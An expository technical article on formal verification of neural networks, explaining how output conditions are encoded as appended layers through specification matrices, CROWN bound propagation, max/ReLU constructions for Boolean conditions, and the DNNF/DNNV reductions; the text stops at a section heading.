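# Encoding output conditions as extra layers in neural network verification

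## What does a verifier check, and what does it mean to turn a condition into layers?

Neural network verification means trying to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set. Testing cannot establish this, because a test covers finitely many inputs and the set is usually infinite. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls robustness the most-studied requirement. A network is robust if a small change to an input, such as a few altered pixels, does not change its answer. Other requirements concern safety. For instance, a network that steers an aircraft should turn right when another aircraft approaches from the left.

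A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. Many verifiers can only bound a network's output, meaning they compute a number that the output cannot fall below for any input in the input set. Most conditions that users care about do not have this form. For example, "the right class is among the top five" describes an ordering, and "the network never picks class A" contains a negation. The usual remedy is to write the condition as a few extra layers, append them to the end of the network, and have the verifier bound the new output instead.

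### The verification problem

A neural network is a function f that maps lists of m numbers to lists of n numbers through a series of layers. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by constant weights and adds constants. An activation function then acts on each resulting number separately. The most important one here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(v) = max(0, v), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In a classifier, the last affine layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities but preserves their order, so the logits alone determine the predicted class. The margin of class A over class B is the difference of their logits, y_A − y_B, which is positive exactly when A has the higher logit.

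Given a network f, an input region C and an output condition Q, a verifier has to decide whether Q(f(x)) holds for every x in C. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) write this as "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", where P(x) means that x is in C.

An example in *FAME* (2026), a paper on formal explanations of network decisions, starts from an image of a handwritten 7 and lets every pixel vary independently by up to 0.05. The region C is a box with one dimension per pixel. For robustness, the logit of 7 must exceed the other nine logits throughout the box, so Q is nine margin conditions joined by AND. In ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, the network takes five measurements of two aircraft and picks one of five advisories. Property 3 forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is directly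 ahead and closing in, so its Q is a NOT.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier can check that a margin stays positive by finding its minimum over C. This would be a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly, if the network had no ReLUs. The ReLUs make it NP-hard, as Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) note in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. Each ReLU whose input can take either sign has two modes, zero or pass-through, so k such ReLUs allow up to 2^k combinations of modes, and in the worst case a solver has to check them all.

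A complete verifier decides every supported condition if it has enough time. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) report in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that Reluplex, an early complete verifier, could take several hours on a single example for a network with 300 neurons. An incomplete verifier is faster because it only computes a lower bound on the minimum. If the bound is positive, the condition holds. If the bound is negative, the verifier returns "unknown", because the condition may fail somewhere in C or the bound may be too far below the true minimum. CROWN, the incomplete method that Zhang and colleagues introduced, handled a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

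Most current complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and runs an incomplete verifier on each, so both kinds depend on good bounds. The annual competition VNN-COMP accepts both. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN, which combines fast bounds with branch and bound, took first place. Another entrant, SuperSimple, first searches for a violation, then computes bounds, and stops without an answer if neither step decides the question. In the competition's scoring, a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. A verifier can be incomplete, but it must be sound, meaning that its "yes" is always true.

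### Interval bounds

The simplest way to bound an output is to compute a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. For an affine layer y = Wv + b with v between l and u, the interval for y has midpoint W(l + u)/2 + b and half-width |W|(u − l)/2, where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. A ReLU maps the interval [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

A toy classifier shows both the method and its weakness. It has a single input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons v₁ = 2x + 1 and v₂ = x, and two logits:

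y_A = ReLU(v₁) + 0.5 and y_B = ReLU(v₂).

The condition is that y_A is greater than y_B for every input x. It holds because the margin y_A − y_B equals 0.5 when x is at most −½ and is larger for every other x. Interval bounds give v₁ in [−1, 3] and v₂ in [−1, 1], so ReLU(v₁) is in [0, 3] and ReLU(v₂) is in [0, 1]. The lowest margin these bounds allow is 0 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is negative, so the verifier has to answer "unknown".

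This calculation combines ReLU(v₁) = 0, which requires x ≤ −½, with ReLU(v₂) = 1, which requires x = 1, even though no input produces both. Interval bounds allow this because they don't track how neurons vary together. The looseness accumulates from layer to layer, and *FAME* describes simple intervals as too loose for deep networks.

### Linear bound propagation

The alternative is to bound the output by a linear function of the input x, which preserves some of the dependence between neurons. CROWN and DeepPoly, published by different groups, both work this way. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes them as mathematically identical.

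Affine layers need no approximation here, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear. Only the ReLUs cause difficulty, and not all of them. Suppose the input v of a ReLU ranges over [l, u]. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is just v; if u is at most 0, it is just 0. When l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is unstable, and the method encloses it between two straight lines:

λv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l), with λ anywhere in [0, 1].

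The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Because the graph bends upwards, it never rises above that line. The lower line passes through the origin and lies at or below v when v is positive and at or below 0 when v is negative, so every choice of λ is valid.

The calculation then runs backwards from the output. At each ReLU, the verifier chooses one of the two lines based on the sign of the ReLU's coefficient, a rule that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Beta-CROWN*. For a lower bound on the output, the verifier uses the lower line when the coefficient is positive, because a smaller ReLU value then makes the output smaller. It uses the upper line when the coefficient is negative, because a larger ReLU value then makes the output smaller. For an upper bound, the rule is reversed.

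In the toy classifier the margin is ReLU(v₁) − ReLU(v₂) + 0.5. The first ReLU has coefficient +1, and its lower line is λv₁. The second has coefficient −1, and its upper line, with l = −1 and u = 1, is (v₂ + 1)/2. Substituting both lines, and then the definitions of v₁ and v₂, gives

y_A − y_B ≥ λ(2x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 = (2λ − ½)x + λ.

The last step is to minimise a linear function over an interval, and the minimum is λ − |2λ − ½|. With λ = 0 or λ = 1, this is −0.5, no better than interval bounds. With λ = ¼, the slope is zero and the bound is 0.25, which proves the condition because it is positive.

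So the choice of λ can decide whether a proof succeeds. Implementations typically pick 0 or 1 by a rule of thumb based on l and u. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead treats the slopes of all unstable ReLUs as free variables and improves them by gradient steps. This is safe because every setting of the slopes yields a valid bound.

For a deeper network, the verifier repeats the affine and ReLU steps until the formula contains only the input. The choice of line at each ReLU depends on the sign of its accumulated coefficient, which is the product of all the weights and line slopes between it and the output, not on the sign of any single weight. The result is a function a·x + c. If the region is a ball of radius ε around x₀ in an ℓp norm, the function's minimum over it is a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The verifier needs l and u for every hidden neuron before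 it starts, because the lines depend on them. It gets these either from interval bounds or, with more computation, by treating each hidden neuron as an output and running the whole backward pass for it.

Linear bound propagation uses a single lower line per ReLU. The triangle relaxation uses two, ReLU(v) ≥ 0 and ReLU(v) ≥ v, together with the same upper line. These three constraints form a triangle, the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU over [l, u]. A linear programming solver can use all three at once, but such solvers are slow on large networks and hard to run in parallel on graphics processors, which is the main reason bound propagation displaced them. For the toy classifier, the triangle yields 0.25, the same bound as the best λ. Xu and colleagues, building on a result by Salman and others, explain that with the same intervals for the hidden neurons, the best slopes recover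 the linear programming bound. The true minimum is 0.5. The gap of 0.25 comes from relaxing each ReLU separately, and no choice of λ removes it.

### Conditions in a logical language

The procedure so far does not handle AND, OR or NOT, but the language of a logical front end includes them. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) take formulas made of arithmetic comparisons and logical connectives, such as "y_A > y_B and y_A > y_C", and search for values that make them true. Newer specification languages go further: in Vehicle, one of two that Cordeiro and colleagues describe, a user can state that a given class scores higher than every other in a short definition with a "for all" over classes.

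Most verifiers read something between these extremes. They take the network in ONNX, the standard exchange format for networks, and the condition as a text file in VNN-LIB, the standard format for verification queries. VNN-LIB began as a subset of the input language of SMT solvers. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, not the desired behaviour, which regularly confuses newcomers. If no input satisfies the file, the condition holds and the verifier reports "unsat". Any input that satisfies the file violates the condition.

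The user therefore has to negate the condition before writing it down, and negation swaps AND and OR. Robustness for three classes requires that y₀ > y₁ AND y₀ > y₂. A counterexample needs only one rival to draw level, so the output part of the file reads

(assert (or (<= Y0 Y1) (<= Y0 Y2))).

A prohibition works the other way round. "The network never picks class 0" means that some other logit is always higher, which is an OR, so its counterexample is an AND: y₀ is at least y₁ and at least y₂. Users do this negation by hand, as Cordeiro and colleagues complain. The revised standard, *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), has "and", "or" and comparisons in its grammar but no "not", so they have to push a negation into the comparisons, changing > to <=. A mistake here is dangerous because the verifier may then return a sound proof of the wrong statement.

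### Conditions as layers

Appending layers to the network makes the logical language unnecessary. The layers compute a function g of the network's outputs, chosen so that g(f(x)) is positive exactly when the condition holds for x. If the verifier supports every operation in g, it can treat f followed by g as a slightly longer network with one output and compute a lower bound on that output over C. If the bound is positive, the condition holds for every x in C.

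In the simplest case, the condition has the form c·y ≥ b, where y is the list of outputs, and Bunel and colleagues add one affine layer with weights c and constant −b. If the minimum of the new output is positive, the condition holds everywhere in the region. If it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample. Papers differ on whether an output of exactly zero counts as success. A margin is the special case with weight 1 on one logit, −1 on another and b = 0. Several such rows stacked together form a specification matrix. For conditions with AND and OR, Bunel and colleagues add layers that take maxima. The practice has become so routine that Wang and colleagues cover it in one sentence, saying that the specification can be treated as an output layer of the network.

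That sentence combines two questions. The first is whether the condition can be stated, which requires a suitable g that uses only operations the verifier can bound. The second is whether the verifier can prove it, which requires the lower bound on g(f(x)) to come out positive when the true minimum is. For example, the toy classifier's condition takes a single subtraction to state and holds by a comfortable margin, but interval bounds cannot prove it, and linear bounds can do so only with a well-chosen slope.

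Bunel and colleagues write that converting a problem to the single-output form does not make it easier to solve. It does let one procedure cover conditions that earlier work had to break into separate queries. The conversion may even make the problem harder for an incomplete verifier, which has to approximate the appended layers too. Baader and colleagues show that two ReLU networks can compute the same function and still give bounds of different tightness. The layers chosen to express the function g can therefore affect whether a verifier can prove a condition, even though whether the condition can be stated depends only on g.

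## How does a specification matrix check linear conditions?

Encoding linear conditions requires appending only one affine layer, whose weights form the specification matrix. This matrix is usually written C, so from here on C refers to the matrix and no longer to the input region.

### Rows and offsets

Each row c of C contains one weight per output, and each row comes with an offset b. The verifier has to show that c·f(x) − b stays positive for every input x in the region. Suppose a network has three logits and class 1 should beat classes 2 and 3. This takes two rows:

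| Row of C | Offset | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0) | 0 | y₁ − y₂ > 0 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 0 | y₁ − y₃ > 0 |

To require that class 1 wins by more than some margin m, the user changes both offsets to m and leaves the rows unchanged. The verifier doesn't need to run again, because subtracting a constant from the output lowers the verifier's bound by exactly that constant. A lower bound of 0.25 on y₁ − y₂ therefore proves every required margin below 0.25 and no larger one.

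Rows can also express conditions unrelated to classes. The row (1, 0, 0) with offset 5 expresses y₁ > 5. Flipping the signs gives (−1, 0, 0) with offset −5, which expresses y₁ < 5. Restricting y₁ to a range takes one row of each kind. The row (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) bounds the average of the three outputs.

Sign conventions vary between papers. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) require cᵀz + d ≤ 0, where z is the list of outputs, so they look for an upper bound on cᵀz + d. Multiplying their c and d by −1 gives the form used here, except that their condition also allows equality. They also let c and d depend on the input, which robustness requires because the correct class differs between images.

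For a classifier with K classes and right class y, the matrix of all margins is 1e_yᵀ − I, where 1 is a column of ones, e_y is a column with a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix. Row y is all zeros because it compares class y with itself, which leaves K − 1 useful rows. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues) gives the transpose, e_y1ᵀ − I, which fits outputs written as a row instead of a column.

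### CROWN's backward pass from C

CROWN normally bounds the raw outputs. For each output, Zhang and colleagues start the backward pass from a vector with a 1 for that output and zeros elsewhere. To check a linear condition, the verifier starts from the row c instead and otherwise follows the same procedure. Lyu (2021) describes CROWN in this general form, as a bound on any weighted sum of a layer's values, such as the margin.

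Take a network with two hidden layers:

z₁ = W₁x + r₁, z₂ = W₂ReLU(z₁) + r₂, y = W₃ReLU(z₂) + r₃.

The first step substitutes the last layer into the condition:

c·y − b = (cW₃)ReLU(z₂) + c·r₃ − b.

This equation is exact. Multiplying the row c by the last weight matrix W₃ gives a new row, cW₃, with one coefficient per neuron in the second hidden layer. The appended layer therefore merges into the existing last layer and adds no relaxation.

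The second step replaces each ReLU with its lower or upper line, according to the sign of the neuron's coefficient in cW₃. In *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Zhang (2021) collects the slopes of these lines in a diagonal matrix D. The entries of D depend on the signs in cW₃, so each row of C needs its own D.

The verifier then substitutes the definition of z₂ and treats the first hidden layer in the same way. The result is a linear lower bound on the condition:

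c·y − b ≥ a·x + d, where a = cW₃D₂W₂D₁W₁.

The number d collects all the constants: the layers' constants r₁, r₂ and r₃, each multiplied by the coefficients that had accumulated when the pass reached it, the constants of the upper lines, and −b. Over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀, the formula from the previous section gives the final bound

a·x₀ + d − ε‖a‖₁,

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a. The row passes if this number is positive.

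The toy classifier from the previous section, with a third class added, shows two rows at work. Its hidden neurons are still v₁ = 2x + 1 and v₂ = x, with x between −1 and 1, and its logits are now

y₁ = ReLU(v₁) + 0.5, y₂ = ReLU(v₂), y₃ = ReLU(v₁) − ReLU(v₂).

Multiplying the first row of C into the last layer gives ReLU(v₁) − ReLU(v₂) + 0.5, the margin from before, and its best lower bound is still 0.25. The second row gives ReLU(v₂) + 0.5, because ReLU(v₁) occurs in both y₁ and y₃ and cancels. The coefficient of ReLU(v₂) is −1 in the first row, which uses the upper line for this neuron, and +1 in the second, which uses the lower line. With slope 0, the lower line gives a bound of 0.5. Both bounds are positive, so class 1 has the highest score everywhere in the region.

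### What merging saves

The cancellation of ReLU(v₁) happens only if the verifier multiplies C into the last layer before it computes any bounds on the logits. A smaller example isolates the effect. Let a hidden value h lie between −1 and 1, and let

y₁ = 3h + 2 and y₂ = 3h + 1.

Here y₁ = 3h + 2 and y₂ = 3h + 1, with h in [−1, 1], so the margin y₁ − y₂ is always 1. A verifier that bounds the logits separately finds that y₁ lies in [−1, 5] and y₂ in [−2, 4], and subtracting these intervals only shows that the margin is at least −1 − 4 = −5. This bound is loose because it uses h = −1 for y₁ and h = 1 for y₂, although both logits depend on the same h. Merging the two rows before computing bounds gives (3 − 3)h + (2 − 1) = 1, which is the exact margin.

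The improvement from merging follows from the interval formula. Suppose a hidden neuron has weight p in the first logit and q in the second, and its interval has half-width ρ. Bounding the logits separately subtracts (|p| + |q|)ρ from the margin's midpoint, while using the merged row subtracts |p − q|ρ. If p and q have the same sign, merging raises the lower bound by twice the smaller of |p| and |q|, times ρ. If they have opposite signs, merging leaves the bound unchanged. In the example, p and q are both 3 and ρ is 1, so merging raises the bound by 6, from −5 to 1.

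Combining two logits into one specification row also tightens linear bounds, even when the logits share no hidden neurons. In the toy classifier, y₁ depends only on v₁ and y₂ only on v₂. Bounding them separately gives y₁ ≥ 0.5 and y₂ ≤ 1, so the margin is only guaranteed to be at least −0.5 and the proof fails. Starting from the row (1, −1, 0) raises the margin's lower bound to 0.25, so the proof succeeds. The separate bounds reach their worst values at different inputs x, while the combined bound is computed with the same x for both logits. Zhang and colleagues present CROWN with separate bounds for the right class and its rival, but note in a footnote that subtracting the two rows of last-layer weights improves the result.

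The way the user appends the layer affects the bounds from an interval verifier. If C is a separate final layer, a verifier that computes intervals layer by layer ignores how the logits depend on each other when it applies C. Merging C into the last layer, by replacing its weights W with CW and its constants r with Cr, avoids this. Both networks compute the same margins, but in the small example the verifier's bound is −5 with the separate layer and 1 with the merged layer. CROWN gives the same result for both because its backward pass multiplies the two matrices.

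Gowal and colleagues call the merging step "elision of the last layer" and measured its effect in training. Their method, interval bound propagation, computes interval bounds at each training step and penalises the network when the worst-case margins are poor. The test was on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with every pixel allowed to vary by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure was verified error, the share of test images for which the bounds fail to prove the right answer. Each figure is the median of ten training runs:

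| Network | Loss function | Without merging | With merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | softplus | 30.09% | 26.21% |
| Small | cross-entropy | 25.67% | 24.94% |
| Medium | softplus | 20.24% | 19.96% |
| Medium | cross-entropy | 18.10% | 18.02% |
| Large | softplus | 18.32% | 18.03% |
| Large | cross-entropy | 16.39% | 16.33% |

Merging helped in every row, but the gain is large only in the first, where the interquartile ranges of the two sets of runs don't overlap (28.63% to 32.03% without merging, 24.99% to 28.49% with it). The small network's two ranges overlap almost entirely with cross-entropy, the loss that Gowal and colleagues recommend. They say the small gains occur because larger networks can adapt during training until their interval bounds are tight.

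These figures probably understate how much merging helps with a network trained by someone else. Gowal and colleagues used the merged bound to evaluate all the networks, including those trained without it, so the table compares two ways of training rather than two ways of checking the same network. Their training had also made the networks easier to verify with intervals. At the same pixel range, their best MNIST network had a verified error of 15.01% with interval bounds and 14.88% with a much slower method based on an exact solver, so merging had little room to improve the result. Ordinary training does not push a network to keep its intervals narrow, and by the formula above, merging tightens the bound more when intervals are wider.

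### The matrix in auto_LiRPA

auto_LiRPA is an open-source library that computes linear bounds for networks written in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework. The name stands for automatic linear relaxation based perturbation analysis. The user writes the network as usual, and the library traces its operations and works out the bounds, much as PyTorch works out gradients.

In auto_LiRPA's *Quick Start*, the user wraps the network in a BoundedModule object, attaches a region such as an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 to the input, and calls compute_bounds. This call has no specification matrix, so it returns a lower and an upper bound for each raw output. These bounds are enough to check a condition on one output, but subtracting them to get a margin repeats the mistake that gave −5.

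The auto_LiRPA documentation describes the argument C as a specification matrix that maps the model's output through an additional linear layer, usually from logits to margins. auto_LiRPA returns bounds for each row of C. The backward pass in Xu and colleagues' algorithm starts with a coefficient matrix at the output node. This matrix is the identity by default, and supplying C in effect replaces the identity with C.

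The `method` argument selects how the library computes the bounds. "IBP" uses intervals throughout. "CROWN" runs backward passes for the hidden neurons and the output. "CROWN-IBP" uses intervals for the hidden neurons and a backward pass only for the final rows, which takes less computation than full CROWN.

The library can also optimise the slopes λ, a method known as α-CROWN. The optimiser needs a single number to improve, but C produces one bound per row, so the library adds the bounds up by default, according to auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*. If each row has its own slopes, the optimiser can raise one bound without lowering another. If rows share slopes, it may increase the sum by raising a bound that is already positive while lowering one that is still negative, so a higher sum doesn't necessarily bring the proof closer to succeeding.

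A separate function determines when to stop. MathWorks, whose MATLAB software offers auto_LiRPA's stopping rules as options, describes one rule that stops once the smallest bound over all the specifications for an input exceeds a threshold. With margin rows, the threshold serves as the offset m.

### The cost of K − 1 rows

Each of the K − 1 rows in a robustness check needs its own backward pass. In practice, the verifier stacks the rows into one matrix and processes them together on a graphics processor, but the arithmetic and memory still grow in proportion to K. The intervals for the hidden neurons don't depend on C, so the verifier can reuse them for every row.

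The share of computation spent on the rows depends on how the verifier gets the intervals for the hidden neurons. Interval bounds take about as much computation as running the network twice, so most of the work goes into the rows. With full CROWN, most of the work goes into the hidden neurons. The MNIST networks that Zhang and colleagues tested had 1,024 neurons to bound in each hidden layer, but only nine margins between one digit and the other nine.

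Xu and colleagues measured the combination that needs less computation, which uses intervals for the hidden neurons and backward passes for the margins. They trained networks on four graphics cards using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For a ResNeXt network, one pass over the training data took 14.78 seconds in ordinary training, 32.44 seconds with interval bounds alone, and 132.70 seconds with the margin rows. Memory use rose from 4.74 to 43.68 gigabytes, and two other large networks ran out of memory. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, all four networks they tried ran out of memory, even with smaller batches of images. They solved this with loss fusion, which replaces the rows with a single output computed from the training loss.

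A large number of classes is harder to handle in training than in verification. Training repeats the calculation for every batch and has to store intermediate results to compute gradients. A verifier checks each input once and can process the rows a few at a time, so a large number of classes slows it down but need not exhaust its memory.

### Only an AND of linear inequalities

The verifier bounds each row separately, and the rows may reach their minima at different inputs. This loses nothing when the condition joins the rows with AND, because "for every x, row 1 and row 2 are both positive" means the same as "row 1 is positive for every x, and row 2 is positive for every x". To find the largest ball in which a classifier is provably robust, Zhang and colleagues therefore search for the largest radius against each rival class separately and take the smallest of the results.

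Conditions joined by OR can't be split this way. For example, the condition "class 3 never wins" requires that y₁ or y₂ is greater than y₃. The outputs (2, 0, 1.5) satisfy it because class 1 wins, and the outputs (0, 2, 1.5) satisfy it because class 2 wins. But class 3 wins at their midpoint, (1, 1, 1.5). Any set of linear inequalities joined by AND that holds at two points also holds at their midpoint, so no specification matrix can express this condition, however many rows it has.

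A user could still try to prove a stronger condition, such as "class 1 always beats class 3", which takes one row. This works only if the same class beats class 3 at every input in the region. If only class 1 beats it at some inputs and only class 2 at others, both single-row checks fail even though the weaker condition holds. The ACAS Xu rule against "clear of conflict" has this form because any of the four other advisories may score higher. Stating the rule exactly requires a nonlinear operation, such as a maximum, in the appended layers.

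## Can AND, OR and NOT be written as layers?

The condition "class 3 never wins" is out of reach of a specification matrix because it joins y₁ > y₃ and y₂ > y₃ with OR. One maximum is enough to state it. The larger of two numbers is positive exactly when at least one of them is, so the verifier can bound

g = max(y₁ − y₃, y₂ − y₃).

The value of g is 0.5 for the outputs (2, 0, 1.5) and (0, 2, 1.5), which satisfy the condition. It is −0.5 for their midpoint (1, 1, 1.5), where class 3 has the highest score.

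### Maximum for OR, minimum for AND

Bunel and colleagues extend this idea to every combination of AND and OR. Each linear inequality cᵢ·y ≥ bᵢ becomes a number gᵢ = cᵢ·y − bᵢ, which one row of an affine layer computes. The connectives then become

- OR: max(g₁, …, g_k)
- AND: min(g₁, …, g_k) = −max(−g₁, …, −g_k).

The rule for AND works because a minimum is positive exactly when all its arguments are. Writing the minimum using a maximum is convenient because some verifiers already support max-pooling layers, which return the largest of a group of numbers and are often used in image networks. The sign changes before and after the maximum are affine, so they merge into the neighbouring layers.

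Each connective outputs a number whose sign indicates whether the expression is true, so that number can be an input to another connective. Formulas can therefore nest to any depth, and Bunel and colleagues conclude that any Boolean formula over linear inequalities can be written as a sequence of linear and max-pooling layers.

NOT flips the sign of g. Negating an OR gives −max(g₁, g₂) = min(−g₁, −g₂), which is the rule that negation swaps OR and AND. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so it becomes max(−g_A, g_B). The only problem is g = 0, because flipping its sign doesn't change it.

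Reluplex had no max-pooling, so Bunel and colleagues also show how to build a maximum from ReLUs. They split a maximum of many numbers into pairs, as in max(max(x₁, x₂), max(x₃, x₄)), and rewrite each pair as

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − l) + l,

where l is a lower bound on x₂. The first ReLU adds the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂, if it does. The second never receives a negative input, so it merely carries x₂ through a layer in which every neuron has a ReLU.

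The bound l has to be valid for the whole input region. A user might compute l = −25 for one region and then reuse the layers on a larger one where x₂ can reach −30. With x₁ = −1 and x₂ = −30, the layers would output 29 + 0 − 25 = 4 instead of −1, so a violated condition would look satisfied.

### A complete example

DroNet is a network that steers a small drone. From a greyscale camera image it predicts a steering angle s and a probability p that the drone is about to hit something. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, use it to illustrate a condition with all three connectives: if p is at most 0.1, then s must lie between −5 and 5 degrees. Without the "if", the condition is

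p > 0.1 OR (s ≥ −5 AND s ≤ 5),

and the rules above turn it into

g = max(p − 0.1, min(s + 5, 5 − s)).

Three possible outputs show how the sign behaves:

| p | s | p − 0.1 | min(s + 5, 5 − s) | g | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | −0.05 | 2 | 2 | holds |
| 0.60 | 8 | 0.50 | −3 | 0.50 | holds |
| 0.05 | 8 | −0.05 | −3 | −0.05 | violated |

To write g with ReLUs only, suppose the verifier already knows that p lies between 0 and 1 and s between −20 and 20. The minimum equals −max(−s − 5, s − 5), and s − 5 is at least −25, so l = −25. The first appended layer has three neurons:

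h₁ = ReLU(−2s), h₂ = ReLU(s + 20), h₃ = ReLU(p).

The minimum is then m = 25 − h₁ − h₂. The outer maximum compares p − 0.1 with m, which is at least −15. With m written out, the second layer has two neurons:

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 25.1), k₂ = ReLU(40 − h₁ − h₂).

The final affine layer returns g = k₁ + k₂ − 15. For the violating output p = 0.05 and s = 8, the first layer gives 0, 28 and 0.05, and the second gives 2.95 and 12. The final layer then returns g = −0.05, as in the table.

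Only h₁ and k₁ can switch between the two modes of a ReLU. The other three neurons never receive a negative input, so they output their input unchanged. A formula with N inequalities needs N − 1 pairwise maxima or minima, so the number of neurons that can switch grows linearly with N.

The function g is not unique. Multiplying p − 0.1 by 100 changes the size of g but leaves its sign the same for every input, so the new function encodes the same condition. Bunel and colleagues interpret a positive minimum as the margin by which a condition holds. Here, that margin depends on the units because the formula compares a probability with an angle in degrees.

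### One procedure for every condition

The construction was mainly meant to put every verification problem into one form. Reluplex needed separate queries for conditions with several OR clauses, and its developers wrote a custom version of the program for each property in the ACAS Xu benchmark. Using a single output whose sign shows whether the property holds let Bunel and colleagues describe several existing verifiers as forms of branch and bound and compare them on the same problems.

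Writing the output conditions as layers only makes verification problems more uniform. It does not make them easier, as Bunel and colleagues acknowledge, because all the ReLUs of the original network remain and the maxima add more ReLUs.

### Turning violations into a class

Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer use a different construction in DNNF, a tool that searches for violations. They start with the set of outputs that break the condition.

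DNNF first negates the condition and puts the result in disjunctive normal form, which is an OR of ANDs. Each of the ANDs, called a disjunct, describes one way to violate the condition. For DroNet there are two:

- p ≤ 0.1 AND s < −5
- p ≤ 0.1 AND s > 5.

A disjunct is a list of linear inequalities, so the outputs that satisfy it form a polytope, a region with flat sides. DNNF writes the polytope as Ay ≤ b, with one row of A and one entry of b per inequality. This form can't express strict inequalities, so DNNF replaces s > 5 with s ≥ 5 + δ, where 5 + δ is the next number after 5 that the computer can represent. In 32-bit arithmetic, δ is about 0.0000005.

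DNNF then appends two layers that detect whether an output lies in the polytope. The hidden layer computes ReLU(Ay − b), so each neuron measures by how much the output breaks one inequality and is zero if the inequality holds. The last layer has two outputs: the sum of these neurons and the constant 0. For the disjunct with s > 5, the sum is

ReLU(p − 0.1) + ReLU(5 + δ − s).

If this sum is positive, the output lies outside the polytope, and DNNF treats the input as class 0, "no violation". If the sum is zero, every inequality of the disjunct holds and the input is a violation. Both outputs are then zero, so a tool has to count a tie as class 1.

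Like Bunel and colleagues' maximum, the sum of ReLUs is positive exactly when at least one input is positive. The formula above therefore expresses "p > 0.1 or s is at most 5", which rules out this disjunct. The maximum becomes more negative as a violation gets worse, while the sum is zero for every violation.

DNNF also adds an affine layer in front of the network that maps the unit cube [0, 1]ⁿ to the box of allowed inputs, and it passes the inputs on to the appended layers. Those layers can therefore check conditions that compare outputs with inputs. They can also check whether an input lies in a region with sloping sides. In that case, the front layer maps the cube to the smallest box around the region, and the appended layers check the remaining inequalities. The published implementation, however, accepted only unions of boxes as input regions.

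### The equivalence theorem

Each disjunct gives one modified network, and a verifier checks whether that network assigns every input in the unit cube to class 0. According to the theorem by Shriver and colleagues, the original network satisfies its condition if and only if every modified network passes this check.

To see why, suppose first that some input x violates the condition. Then x and its output satisfy every inequality in at least one disjunct. The front layer maps the unit cube onto the whole box of allowed inputs, so some point z in the cube maps to x. At z, all the ReLUs in that disjunct's hidden layer output zero, and the sum is zero. The modified network therefore puts z in class 1, and the answer for it is no.

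Conversely, suppose that a modified network puts some z in class 1. Its sum is then zero. The terms of the sum are non-negative, so each of them is zero and every inequality of the disjunct holds. Running z through the front layer therefore gives the counterexample, an input x that violates the original condition.

The same group built this reduction into DNNV, a tool that translates problems for 13 existing verifiers. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) describes a version that changes the output side but not the input region. In one example, a network that recognises clothing must not score "pullover" lower than "sneaker" when it classifies an image as a coat. The verifier MIPVerify cannot take this condition directly, but it can take the robustness problem that DNNV makes from it.

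Of 223 combinations of verifier and benchmark that might work in principle, 68 could run without DNNV and 166 could run with it. The reduction explains only part of this increase, since DNNV also translates file formats and simplifies layers that some verifiers don't support. These counts don't measure whether the verifiers could prove anything.

### Why DNNF wanted a robustness problem

An adversarial attack is an algorithm that looks for a small change to an input that makes a classifier switch class. Such attacks usually follow the network's gradient, which makes them fast even on large networks, but they apply only to robustness. If an attack on the modified DroNet moves an image from class 0 to class 1, the changed image breaks the steering rule, so existing attacks can find violations of steering rules too.

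The sum of ReLUs also suits gradient-based search. Every inequality that the current output violates contributes to the sum, so the search can reduce all the violations together. With a maximum, the gradient depends only on the largest argument.

Shriver and colleagues compared five attacks and a random testing tool with several verifiers, allowing an hour per problem. On 100 problems about a self-driving car network, the verifiers found 33 violations, while the attacks and random testing found 82, including those 33. The verifiers found no violations of ten DroNet conditions because they did not support the network's residual blocks, in which a connection skips over some layers. Two attacks, the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent, found violations of all ten. The verifiers were most competitive on the small ACAS Xu networks, where the attacks and random testing found only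 three violations that the verifiers missed.

These results show how much the reduction helps a search for counterexamples, but they provide little evidence about how much it helps with proofs. In *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), the DNNF team say their tool only looks for counterexamples, so a failed search does not settle whether the property holds. The verifiers in the comparison are also old. α,β-CROWN, for example, now supports residual connections.

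*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) later used DNNF in the same role. It built a network from data about a physical system, then ran attacks through DNNF to look for inputs that break a requirement on the system.

### Agate

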